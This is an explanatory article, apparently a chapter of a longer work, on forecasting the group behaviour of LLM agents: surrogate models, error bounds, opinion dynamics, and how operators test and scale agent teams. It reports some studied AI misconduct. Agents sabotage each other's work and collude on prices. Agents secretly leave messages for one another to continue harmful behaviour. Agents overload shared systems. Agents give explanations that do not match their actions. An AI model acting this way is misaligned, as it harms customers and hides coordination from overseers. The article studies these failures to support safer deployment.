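Finally, a forecaster has to know the network. Baumann and Starnini generated theirs, so they knew how many links each agent had before they began measuring. Real networks change as accounts join and leave, and their links may be more unequally distributed. On Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, a small minority of agents has most of the followers, according to *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026). Links in the simulations run both ways, so each agent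 has as many followers as agents it follows. On a platform like Moltbook these numbers can differ, so a forecast would have to separate the number an agent follows, which affects how it responds, from the number that follow it, which affects how far its posts travel.

The theory also assumes that an agent's degree is unrelated to its contacts' degrees, but *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that highly connected agents on Moltbook interact preferentially with less connected ones. Gleeson and Porter describe a version of the theory that allows for such patterns. The theory loses accuracy when an agent's contacts are often linked to one another, but *Cascades on a class of clustered random networks* (Hackett, Melnik and Gleeson, 2010) extended it to one type of network with such links.

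The number of queries needed may be a harder problem to overcome. An agent with k contacts can see from 1 to k of them share, so the number of queries grows with the square of the largest degree (number of contacts). Measuring every combination up to 10,000 contacts, with 200 queries each, would take about 10 billion queries per post. A forecaster would have to measure some degrees and estimate the rest, and Baumann and Starnini say it is an open question whether the responses are regular enough for that. Agents with very high degrees need the most queries, but a cascade reaches them disproportionately often, so a poor estimate for them would make the forecast less accurate than their small number suggests.

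## Why a good model of each agent can still give a poor forecast of the group

Baumann and Starnini could predict cascades from the behavior of single agents because each agent saw only a post and two numbers, and remembered nothing. Agents that exchange written arguments over several rounds are harder to imitate. A surrogate model may predict each agent's next decision well when it is given the real record of earlier rounds, but go wrong when it simulates the whole group without that record.

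### Predicting from the record and running alone

Suppose a surrogate of the refund agents approves doubtful requests slightly too often. A researcher can test it with one-step prediction, which means giving it the ten recorded decisions that a real agent saw and comparing its answer with the agent's. A mistake in one test doesn't affect the next, because each test starts from real decisions.

To forecast what the team will do, the surrogate has to fill the list itself, which is called a rollout. Its extra approvals go on the list and give the simulated agents, which try to stay consistent, a reason to approve more. The list may end up unlike anything in the data the researcher used to fit the surrogate.

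These errors don't always grow. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, gives a limit on the error after T rounds:

error ≤ ε × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1))

Here ε is the largest error that the surrogate adds in one round, and L is the largest factor by which one round can multiply an existing error. With ε at 0.01, the error after eight rounds is at most 0.02 if L is 0.5, 0.08 if L is 1, and 0.49 if L is 1.5. A surrogate with the same accuracy per round can therefore be reliable for one group and useless for another.

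Itkin's surrogates are formulas with 2 to 12 adjustable numbers, fitted to an LLM's answers to only a few hundred to a few thousand prompts from the simulation. The fitting doesn't use group outcomes, so these can be used to test the surrogates, but only if they depend on what the agents decide. In EconAgent, a simulated economy, LLM households choose each month whether to work and how much to spend. The simulation reproduces Okun's law, the tendency of unemployment to fall when output grows. Itkin found that a rule with no realistic behaviour also reproduces the law, because the law follows from the simulation's accounting.

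A surrogate can also fail because it gives every agent the same average input. In an invented example, each agent shares a post with probability 0.01 when 10 per cent of its contacts have shared it, 0.05 when 30 per cent have, and 0.61 when 50 per cent have. If 10 per cent of contacts have shared the post for half the agents and 50 per cent have for the other half, then on average 31 per cent of agents will share it. A surrogate that gives every agent the average input, 30 per cent, predicts that only 5 per cent will.

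This error disappears if the response is a straight line. As Itkin added EconAgent households that each misjudged the economy in their own way, the surrogate's error kept shrinking for spending, where the response is nearly straight. For work decisions, where the response is strongly curved, the error should in theory stop shrinking at about 29 households, and the measured error was already flat at 100.

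### Opinions that behave like magnets

*Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extensive test of surrogates for LLM agents. The test used 9,600 simulated groups of 32 agents, with four runs for each combination of four models, 60 questions and ten networks. Forty of the questions were maths problems with two possible answers, and 20 were political statements to agree or disagree with. El and colleagues kept only questions on which the agents' answers varied, since otherwise discussion would have nothing to change.

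Each agent had a persona. For political statements, this was a profile based on a real person, and for maths it was the worked solution to a different problem. Each network link was labelled friendly or unfriendly. In each of eight rounds, an agent read its neighbours' latest messages, sorted by whether it tended to agree or disagree with the sender. It then gave an answer without reasoning and wrote two sentences in support. It had no memory of earlier rounds.

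El and colleagues described these groups with the Ising model, a standard model of magnets and a relative of the formula that Bialek and colleagues used for starlings' flight directions. Agent i's opinion, s_i, is 1 or −1, and every arrangement of opinions has an energy:

E = −½ × sum over i and j of J_ij × s_i × s_j − sum over i of g_i × s_i

J_ij is 1 if agents i and j have a friendly link, −1 if they have an unfriendly one and 0 if they have no link. The field g_i is agent i's own leaning on the question, which El and colleagues estimated from the question and the agent's persona. The energy is low when friendly agents agree, unfriendly agents disagree, and each agent holds the opinion it leans towards. El and colleagues interpret the energy as social pressure, which agents tend to reduce, though with some randomness.

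This leads to a rule for an agent's next opinion. With the same strength for friendly and unfriendly links, the rule did little better than chance in some cases, so El and colleagues let the strengths differ. Their version has three strengths, but it is equivalent to this one with two:

P(next opinion is 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−h)), where h = a × F + b × U + g

F is the sum of the friendly neighbours' opinions and U is the sum of the unfriendly neighbours'. Suppose a is 1, b is 0.2 and g is −0.5, which means the agent leans slightly towards disagreeing. If two friendly neighbours agree with a statement and one unfriendly neighbour disagrees, h is 2 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 1.3, and the agent agrees with probability 0.79.

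The fitted value of a was between 0.99 and 3.03 for every model and type of question, while b was never above 0.73. In six of the eight combinations b was positive, so agents moved slightly towards even the neighbours they supposedly tended to disagree with. This helps to explain why the groups moved towards consensus, since two opposing camps stay apart only if agents move away from neighbours they disagree with.

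### Accuracy after one round and after eight

Most agents keep their opinion from one round to the next, so a rule that predicts no change would often be right. El and colleagues therefore averaged the accuracy over four cases: changing to 1, changing to −1, staying at 1 and staying at −1. Predicting no change then scores 50 per cent for one step. The table gives the scores of the fitted rule on questions that the researchers had not used for fitting:

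| Model | Political, next opinion | Political, rollout | Maths, next opinion | Maths, rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.0% | 76.2% | 86.2% | 68.2% |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 75.4% | 67.8% | 80.5% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 81.2% | 70.8% | 86.3% | 65.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.4% | 68.4% | 77.3% | 62.8% |

In the rollouts, the rule had to predict all eight rounds from only the opinions held before any discussion. Predicting that everybody keeps their initial opinion gives a score of 54 to 65 per cent on this test. The fitted rule beats that baseline by 25 to 36 points when predicting the next opinion, but by only 5 to 13 points in rollouts.

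On new kinds of network, the rule predicted one step ahead well but eight steps less reliably. El and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o-mini on grids and other networks unlike the random ones they had used for fitting. Accuracy was between 85 and 98 per cent for one step, and between 60 and 89 per cent for eight-step rollouts. On maths questions, the rule predicted the next opinion better on a triangular grid than on unseen random networks (88.1 against 85.0 per cent), but its rollouts were less accurate (59.7 against 65.9 per cent).

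The reversal is clearer in a run with 64 agents on newer models, half using GPT-5.6-sol and half DeepSeek-V4-Flash. El and colleagues call the network rule the best method here too, which is true for predicting the next opinion. On maths questions it scored 80.0 per cent, compared with 75.0 per cent for a simpler rule that uses only the group's average opinion. But in rollouts the simpler rule scored 70.9 per cent and the network rule 67.4 per cent.

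The network rule was better at predicting what share of groups would end in each way, such as keeping their majority, reversing it or staying split. When El and colleagues drew each opinion at random from the fitted probabilities, the predicted shares were off by an average of about 3 percentage points for maths and 5 for politics. The simulated agents changed their minds too often, but these errors largely cancelled out across the group. *Physics of Agents* notes that a model can predict the right mix of outcomes without predicting the right outcome for a particular group. Repeats with the same personas, question and network often ended differently, so no surrogate could have predicted them all.

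Other studies also find that a model can be accurate for individuals or for the group without being accurate for both. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) reports this for LLM agents standing in for people in repeated games on a network. A surrogate model can also work well at both levels. In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, Guan, He and colleagues (2025) used a small neural network to replace varying shares of the LLM decisions, from none to all, in a network of 10,000 agents. The group's opinions followed similar curves at every share, with nearly the same turning points.

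### When better individual predictions don't help the group forecast

In *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, Itkin (2026) reanalysed the data from *Physics of Agents* to see which information improves each kind of prediction. Itkin discarded 145 runs with inconsistent records, leaving 9,455, and fitted several surrogates of the same type with different inputs. All of them used an agent's current and initial opinions and the round. One also used the group's average opinion. A network surrogate added the number of friendly and unfriendly neighbours and their opinions, and a history surrogate added opinions from the two previous rounds. Unlike the original rule, these surrogates had no information about the question or the persona.

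Itkin scored individual predictions by log loss, which is low when a surrogate gives a high probability to what the agent did. For the group, Itkin measured how far the simulated average opinion, on a scale from −1 to 1, was from the real one. The 16 settings combined four models, two types of question and two tests of transfer. Both tests used new questions, and one also used grids where every link was friendly.

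Giving the surrogate the neighbours' opinions improved its individual predictions in all 16 settings. On new questions, it also reduced the average group error by 0.032, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.019 to 0.047. On new questions and grids together, the reduction was 0.024, but the interval ran from −0.006 to 0.056, so it is unclear whether the neighbours' opinions improved the group forecast. The improvement became clear when Itkin also gave the surrogate information about personas and questions. The group improvement on new questions was clear in only two of five other random divisions of the questions.

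Even the network surrogate sometimes had large errors. For Qwen on maths questions, its average group error was about 0.49, a quarter of the scale.

The sharpest reversal came from Llama agents discussing political statements on the grids:

| What the surrogate knew | Log loss per decision | Error in average opinion |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own opinions and the round | 0.224 | 0.171 |
| Also the group's average opinion | 0.183 | 0.421 |
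| Also the neighbours' opinions | 0.145 | 0.531 |
| Also the two previous rounds | 0.127 | 0.488 |

The surrogate that was worst at predicting individuals gave by far the best group forecast. Itkin chose this case because it shows a reversal, and it covers only six statements. The network surrogate had a lower group error than the surrogate with only the average opinion in 14 of the 16 settings, though the difference was often too small to be sure of.

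### A ceiling on the group error

How can a surrogate improve on every agent and get worse on the group? Itkin answers with two standard results from probability theory. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the surrogate's probabilities are from the true ones. For one yes-or-no decision with true probability p and predicted probability q, it is

d = p × ln(p / q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

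If the true probability is 50 per cent and the surrogate predicts 52.2 per cent, d is about 0.001. Adding up the average divergence over all agents and rounds gives a total, D. To this Itkin adds a term for correlations, because the surrogate draws each agent's opinion separately, while real agents may move together in ways that their recorded opinions do not predict. The error in any average group outcome is then limited by

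error ≤ range × √(D / 2)

where the range is the distance between the lowest and highest possible values of the outcome.

With 32 agents, eight rounds and a divergence of 0.001 per decision, and ignoring correlations, D is 32 × 8 × 0.001 = 0.256. An average opinion can run from −1 to 1, so its range is 2, and the limit is

2 × √(0.256 / 2) = 0.72

So even if a surrogate is off by only about two percentage points per decision, this result does not rule out an error of more than a third of the scale in its forecast of the group.

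This is an upper bound, and the actual error can be smaller. If the agents ignored one another, and each had a 50 per cent chance of agreeing where the surrogate predicts 52.2 per cent, the forecast of the average opinion would be off by only about 0.045. When agents interact, the error depends on whether their interactions cancel out the small errors or compound them, which the formula does not determine.

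The formula's upper limit on the error is too high to guarantee that most surrogates will forecast the group accurately. To guarantee an error of at most 0.1 in the same group, the divergence would have to be about 0.00002 per decision, fifty times smaller. For 1,000 agents with a divergence of 0.001, the formula gives a limit of 4, which rules nothing out because the error can't exceed 2. Large groups can be easier to forecast than this limit suggests, as the naming game showed, but the formula can't prove that they are.

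The formula also explains how the Llama result is possible. Better predictions of individual agents lower the ceiling on the group forecast's error, but the actual error can still rise as long as it stays below that ceiling.

### Past opinions and a much simpler model

The history surrogate improved individual predictions in 15 of the 16 settings but had no clear average effect on group forecasts. The agents in *Physics of Agents* had no memory of earlier rounds, but they read messages, while the surrogate receives only opinions. Past opinions may improve its individual predictions by providing clues about what those messages said.

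The wording of messages can affect whether agents agree with a statement. In a separate test with agents running Gemma or a larger Qwen model, Itkin replaced the explanations in messages with bare agreement or disagreement, without changing any of the opinions expressed. Gemma agents then agreed with the statement 10.5 percentage points more often, while Qwen agents showed no overall change. None of Itkin's surrogates could have predicted the change in Gemma agents, because the surrogates would have received identical inputs in both cases.

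Itkin also ran new groups of 16 and 64 agents with these two models. The surrogates had learned from four older statements and forecast discussions of 20 new ones. Adding past opinions to the network surrogate improved individual predictions for both models. It also improved group forecasts for Qwen but made them worse for Gemma. Itkin traced much of the Gemma error to the surrogate's use of its own simulated opinions as past opinions. These pushed the forecast towards agreement by 0.13 on average, compared with 0.02 when the surrogate started from three real rounds.

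This looked like a difference between the two models, so Itkin ran the test again on 24 more statements, after settling on the surrogates and comparisons before collecting any answers. Forecasts from the initial opinions no longer showed a clear effect of history for either model. The choice of statements made a much larger difference. For Gemma, the same network surrogate had an average squared error of 0.67 on the earlier statements and 0.03 on the new ones.

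When the surrogates received the first three real rounds and had to predict the next three, past opinions reduced the squared error by 12 per cent with Qwen. A far simpler model did much better. It ignored the network and used the three rounds to estimate two numbers: the chance that an agent who agrees will still agree in the next round, and the chance that one who disagrees will switch. Its squared error was 0.0135, compared with 0.144 for the network surrogate, although Itkin had used the same three rounds to adjust that surrogate's general tendency to agree. Even assuming that no agent changed its opinion after the third round gave an error of only 0.025.

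The simple model has an advantage in rollouts. Suppose 90 per cent of those who agree continue to agree and 20 per cent of those who disagree switch. If x is the share who agree now, the share in the next round is

0.9x + 0.2 × (1 − x) = 0.2 + 0.7x

An error in x shrinks to 70 per cent of its size each round. A rollout of this model can't enlarge an existing error, whatever the two probabilities are, because the multiplier is the difference between them and so is never larger than 1.

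The result doesn't show that Qwen agents ignored their neighbours, because the two models were fitted differently. The network surrogate's estimate of how strongly neighbours matter came from other statements, and the three rounds adjusted only one of its parameters. The simple model was fitted entirely to the discussion it was forecasting. With Gemma, the adjusted network surrogate had the lower squared error, 0.013 against 0.021, but the evidence was too weak to establish a real difference.

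## When a forecast of group behaviour is safe to rely on

Surrogate models forecast some discussions among agents well and others badly, so anyone who deploys a group of agents has to decide how far to trust a forecast. A forecaster who can test the agents has much more evidence than one who has only their specifications. Some researchers argue that the good behaviour of each agent is a poor guide to what the group will do, and they are right about forecasts based on specifications alone.

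### The argument about unruly swarms

Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, imagine a hundred fishing boats that receive a radio order to turn back because of whales. Ninety obey. The other ten return with a full catch, and next time fewer captains may turn back. An "unruly swarm" is a population of agents whose behaviour "cannot be predicted by aligning agents individually". The argument has three premises:

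1. Developers align agents one at a time, and a collection of aligned agents is not necessarily an aligned collective.
2. Real environments will also contain agents with different values, or with none.
3. Agents have no equivalent of the norms, reputations and laws that restrain people, so those that ignore a warning may outcompete those that heed it.

Bariach and Law accept that safer agents probably make the environment safer. They conclude that developers should invest as seriously in the conditions under which agents interact as in the agents themselves.

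The first premise has the most evidence. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides group failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Experiments in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) produced all three.

In the test of coordination, four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and each agent also knew facts that the others didn't. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 were right in about 85 per cent of 400 trials, while groups running the other models were right in 17 to 36 per cent.

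The conflict arose when three copies of a model each had to convert the same program into a different programming language. None knew about the others at first, and they soon began to sabotage one another's work. The agents that colluded sold the same product, and each tried to maximise its own profit. They agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and they still matched prices when they had only a public list.

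Anthropic concludes that coordination doesn't follow naturally from intelligence or from the alignment of individuals. But the choice of model makes a large difference. Mythos 5 agents ended 98 per cent of the conflicts over the program with a truce, while most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. A better model may remove a group failure, but finding out requires a test with several agents.

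The second premise is hard to dispute for a public network, but it may not hold for a team whose operator chooses every member. The third is a prediction about which agents will spread, and whether it is right depends on how people choose agents.

Even if all three premises hold, a group's behaviour may still be predictable. The premises show only that nobody can infer it from the fact that each member is aligned. Flint, Baumann and their colleagues measured how single agents responded and accurately forecast group behaviour from those measurements, which is consistent with all three premises.

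### Testing the agents themselves

Researchers who study starlings have to experiment on a model of the bird, but those who study LLM agents can experiment on the agents themselves. They can copy an agent, show each copy a different message, and run the same group again with one thing changed. Najarro and colleagues add that an experimenter can read and edit the files an agent uses as its memory, then replay events to see what difference the edit makes. Paliskara and colleagues did something similar when they repeated failed group orders with the early checkout blocked.

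This is a good reply to the claim that groups of agents are unpredictable, but it has limits. Najarro and colleagues also suggest asking agents why they acted as they did, but what an agent did in a replay is better evidence than its explanation. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that an agent's explanation may not reflect what produced the action, and that agents sometimes act differently from what their stated reasoning implies.

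The tests also apply only to the agent as tested. Reid and colleagues advise treating an agent with a reworded prompt or an extra tool as a different agent, because such small changes can alter what the group does. They recommend rewording the prompts without changing their meaning to see whether the group's behaviour changes. If it does, a forecast based on one wording deserves little trust.

### Strategies written as code

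Forecasters can best predict what a group will do when they can inspect each agent's entire rule. To make this possible, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had a model describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a short computer program. The programs then played the games without further input from the model.

The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Half of the prompts asked for a selfish strategy or used a synonym such as "opportunistic", and the other half asked for a collective one or used a word such as "altruistic". With 512 strategies for each model, attitude and game, there were 9,216 programs. They played three games, each 20 rounds long:

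| Game | Choice in each round | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Contribute one unit or keep it | The contributions double, and everybody gets an equal share |
| Collective risk | Contribute one unit or keep it | Everybody gets two units if at least half the group contributes |
| Shared stock | Take a small share or one twice as large | The remaining stock grows back, fully if everybody took a small share |

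Players could not communicate and saw only how many others had cooperated in earlier rounds. Group size changes the incentives even though the rules stay the same. In the public goods game, a player who contributes one unit gets back 2/n units in a group of n, which is half a unit in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64.

Willis and colleagues tested groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 agents, with every mixture of one model's selfish and collective strategies. They scored each group's total reward from 0 (the worst possible result) to 100 per cent (the best). In the public goods game, the scores of Claude and GPT groups collapsed when the share of collective strategies fell to around 40 per cent. Gemini groups scored well even when every strategy was selfish.

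Gemini did worse with the shared stock, and a test with small groups would not have revealed this. Groups of four scored well with any mixture of strategies, but groups of 64 reached only 50 per cent even when all their strategies were collective.

#### What a reader of the code can work out

Reading the agents' code is sometimes enough to predict what a group will do. Willis and colleagues printed the program closest to the average of each set for the public goods game. GPT's typical selfish program keeps its unit in the first round, and never contributes again once fewer than half of the others have contributed in two rounds in a row. A group of copies would therefore never contribute. As expected, real groups of GPT's selfish strategies scored close to the minimum.

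The same reasoning gives the wrong answer for Gemini. Its typical selfish program also keeps its unit in the first round, then waits until half the group has contributed, so a group of copies would never contribute either. Yet actual groups of Gemini's selfish strategies did well, because many of the 512 programs contribute in the first round. Reading only the typical program would miss the ones that start the cooperation, much as an averaged response hid the agents that spread the gun-rights post.

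Forecasting a mixed group requires knowing how common each kind of program is and how the programs respond to one another over 20 rounds, which in practice means running them.

No one can test a program in every situation it might meet in a large group. Willis and colleagues tested every situation in games with four players and seven rounds, where there are 5,461 possible records of how many others cooperated. With 64 players and 20 rounds, there are about 2 × 10³⁴. They acknowledge that behaviour measured among four players may not carry over to larger groups.

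Most deployed agents are harder to forecast than these programs, because the model makes a new decision at each step. Where the task allows it, an operator could have agents commit to readable programs. Someone could then at least reject a dangerous rule before it runs.

### Teams run by one operator

When one organisation controls all the agents, it can choose the model, prompts, tools and connections, and test exactly that combination. It needs to measure how each agent responds to the situations the others create, how much load the shared systems can handle, and how the group performs over repeated runs. It can simulate nearly everything except the outside world, which includes the customers who write to the agents.

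Reid and colleagues propose four stages of testing: simple simulations, tests in a realistic but isolated environment, a small pilot with extra human supervision, and full deployment with monitoring. If a later stage contradicts an earlier one, the operator should find out why before continuing. Close supervision during the pilot may hide coordination problems that appear only when people supervise less.

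How much testing is enough depends on what a failure would cost. If a team completes n independent runs without a failure, the highest failure rate still compatible with that record, at 95 per cent confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

Thirty runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of nearly 10 per cent. That may be acceptable for a team of agents that drafts newsletters, but not for one that decides which patients to treat. It takes about 300 clean runs to rule out a rate above 1 per cent, and about 3,000 to rule out one above 0.1 per cent. For rare failures, Reid and colleagues prefer tests that try to provoke them, for example by adding a faulty agent or cutting off access to a tool.

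Because no simulation matches deployment exactly, Reid and colleagues also suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor, which should be larger when the simulation is less trustworthy. A rate of 2 per cent and a factor of 5 would give an estimate of 10 per cent. If the simulation produced no failures, the estimate would be zero whatever the factor, so it is more cautious to multiply the upper limit on the failure rate instead. After 30 clean runs that limit is almost 10 per cent, and a factor of 3 would give an estimate of almost 30 per cent.

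A safety factor is little help near a tipping point, where the failure rate may jump from almost nothing to one half. A forecast is safe to rely on there only if the distance to the tipping point is larger than the likely error in estimating it. Baumann and Starnini's theory put the tipping point for one post at 16 initial sharers, but the agents needed about 30. An operator whose forecast had an error of that size could rely on it with 5 initial sharers or with 100, but not with 20.

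#### A team of a thousand

Anthropic's experience with large teams is a useful check on how well small tests predict the behaviour of larger groups. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng et al., 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Dozens of agents had already produced such a proof in September 2026, taking 11 days with a researcher's direction and a platform built for the purpose. The team of 1,000 had neither and took 28.7 hours. It used a third as many output tokens, and its proof was a seventh as long.

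The agents received 60 statements to prove, 47 results from the earlier proof, and a one-sentence outline of the route. One agent was the lead and the other 999 were helpers. They claimed tasks and shared notes in a common database, and a grader checked every proof they submitted.

Reaching this size required a change unrelated to the agents' instructions. At first, all the agents in a team shared one machine. At about 100 agents, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, storage or processing power. Zhang and colleagues then gave each agent its own small virtual machine. Testing a single agent would not have revealed this limit, and testing ten might not have either.

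The success doesn't show that large teams generally work. The later team used a newer model and had results from the first proof, so comparing the two runs doesn't isolate the effect of team size. The task also divides easily into parts, and a computer can check whether each part is correct, but a team that decides on refunds has no such check.

Results were worse on tasks where agents depend more on one another. Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game for 12 hours and measured what share of their proposed changes ended up in the common code. This share fell as the teams grew, steeply so for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, those two models proposed 876 and 980 changes but completed few.

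Newer models completed most of their work, though the games were bad in every case. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview reached high completion rates largely by keeping to their own files, and only Sonnet 5 combined a high rate with real sharing of code. An operator who saw only the completion rate might conclude that all three could work closely together, and be wrong about Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

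Even a closed team may have contacts its operator doesn't know about. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) describes agents that were supposed to work independently but found a way to leave messages for one another. Some then cited what the others were doing as a reason to continue harmful behaviour. A forecast that treated those agents as separate would have used the wrong interaction set. In the Fermat project, each agent had no internet access and could reach the others only through a gateway to the shared database and code, which makes the list of possible contacts much easier to trust.

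### Populations that nobody controls

*Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) contrasts a population of agents that has a single owner with the kind likely to come next, in which agents from many people and organisations negotiate prices and make bookings with one another. A forecaster can't copy those agents or read their prompts. Their owners may change models overnight, and there may be no full record of which agents deal with which.

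A forecaster who does not run the system has to estimate which kinds of agents are present and in what proportions, who interacts with whom, and how quickly both are changing, all of which an operator could look up. Simulation can still show what would happen under each plausible estimate, as the tests by Willis and colleagues do for every mixture of selfish and collective strategies. Suppose a population resembled the Claude groups in the public goods game, whose scores collapsed at around 40 per cent collective strategies. An estimate of 80 per cent could be 15 points too high and the true share would still be well above that level, but the same error in an estimate of 50 per cent would put the true share below it.

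The margin can also shrink by itself. To study this, Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users, each with an assistant from one of the three models and with one of the two attitudes. After every few games, each user looked at one other user and sometimes copied that user's model and attitude. The probability of copying was

1 / (1 + e^−(difference in reward))

where rewards ran from 0 to 1. A user copied someone with the same reward half the time, and copied someone who had done better by the largest possible amount 73 per cent of the time. These are the results after 2,000 generations:

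| Game | Score, groups of 4 | Score, groups of 64 | Users with collective strategies, groups of 4 | Users with collective strategies, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared stock | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Selfish strategies took over in large groups in all three games, much as Bariach and Law feared for the fishing fleet. Willis and colleagues think small groups did better in two of the games because some happened to contain only collective strategies, and these did so well that others copied them. If half of the users have collective strategies, all the members of a random group of four will have them 6 per cent of the time. For a group of 64, this practically never happens.

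The result supports the third premise of the swarm argument, but only under certain conditions. The simulated users cared only about reward, had no loyalty to a model and could switch freely. Nobody could build a reputation or punish a cheat. Willis and colleagues present the results as indications of risk rather than precise predictions, and they suggest adding reputations, communication or limits on what agents may do.

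#### Evidence from live systems

Data from a live platform can correct some of a simulation's assumptions. For example, a forecaster can use the real network of AI agents from the Moltbook studies in a theory like Baumann and Starnini's. But the pattern of links doesn't show how the agents respond to what they see, and those responses may differ from one owner's agent to the next.

Shapira, Sap and colleagues, in *Agents of Chaos*, came closer to observing responses under realistic conditions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with agents that had persistent memory, email accounts, a chat service and control of their own files, and sometimes tried to make them fail. Such exercises are good for finding types of failure that nobody thought to simulate, but they can't show how often those failures would occur on a public platform, which would have different people and agents, and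 far more of them.

For an open population, a range of outcomes therefore reflects the uncertainty better than a single forecast, and it needs regular updating. If the range includes a harmful outcome, limiting how much any agent can spend or how fast it can act may be a better response than improving the simulation, because such limits reduce the damage whichever forecast is right.

### A team that grows from 5 to 500

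Suppose that the shop from the earlier example has five refund agents, each of which has passed its tests alone, and wants 500. The model, prompt and tools will stay the same, and each agent will still see the ten latest decisions. Some of the existing measurements remain useful:

| Measurement | At 500 agents | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the refund policy | Still valid | The test doesn't involve other agents |
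| Response to a given list of ten decisions | Still valid for the lists tested | The list doesn't get longer |
| Error rate on a single request | Still valid for similar requests, but the number of errors grows | There are 100 times as many decisions |
| Response to messages from other agents | Repeat | There may be many more messages |
| Willingness to act on a problem | Repeat | Agents in a larger team may leave it to others |
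| Speed and capacity of shared systems | Repeat | The load is much greater |
| Group outcomes and tipping points | Repeat | They depend on everything above |
| Share of decisions that people can check | Repeat | The number of staff may not grow |

The second row is the easiest to misread. If each agent makes one decision a minute, the ten latest decisions cover two minutes in a team of five but 1.2 seconds in a team of 500. While an agent takes 30 seconds to decide, its colleagues make about two decisions in the small team and about 250 in the large one, where the list it read is long out of date by the time it acts. Agents still respond the same way to any given list, but in the large team they see different lists and act on more outdated information. The shop can reuse the measured responses in a simulation if it also simulates these delays.

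The error rate needs similar care. Suppose five agents make 2,400 decisions in an eight-hour day and wrongly pay out on one request in 10,000. They would make about one wrong payment every four days. At the same rate, 500 agents would make 24 a day. A test of 300 requests without a mistake would rule out only error rates above about 1 per cent, so the 500 agents could still make nearly 2,400 wrong payments a day.

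These errors may also happen at the same time. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time chose the same name for their copy of the code. A false story that persuades one refund agent would probably persuade many of its copies, so the shop should test what happens when hundreds of customers tell the same story on one day.

The shared systems could fail before any of this matters. When Anthropic had agents manage jobs on a system with limited capacity and gave them no way to coordinate, the agents set up programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Each agent had a reason to send requests often, and if only five agents had done so, nobody might have noticed.

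Reid and colleagues recommend adding agents to a simulation step by step to look for tipping points. The steps have to reach the planned size, because tests with 5, 20 and 50 agents could have looked fine on the shared machine that failed at about 100. The shop should therefore simulate all 500 agents, with the real delays and limits on its payment system. It should then simulate more than 500, because a team that works at that size might fail with slightly more agents.
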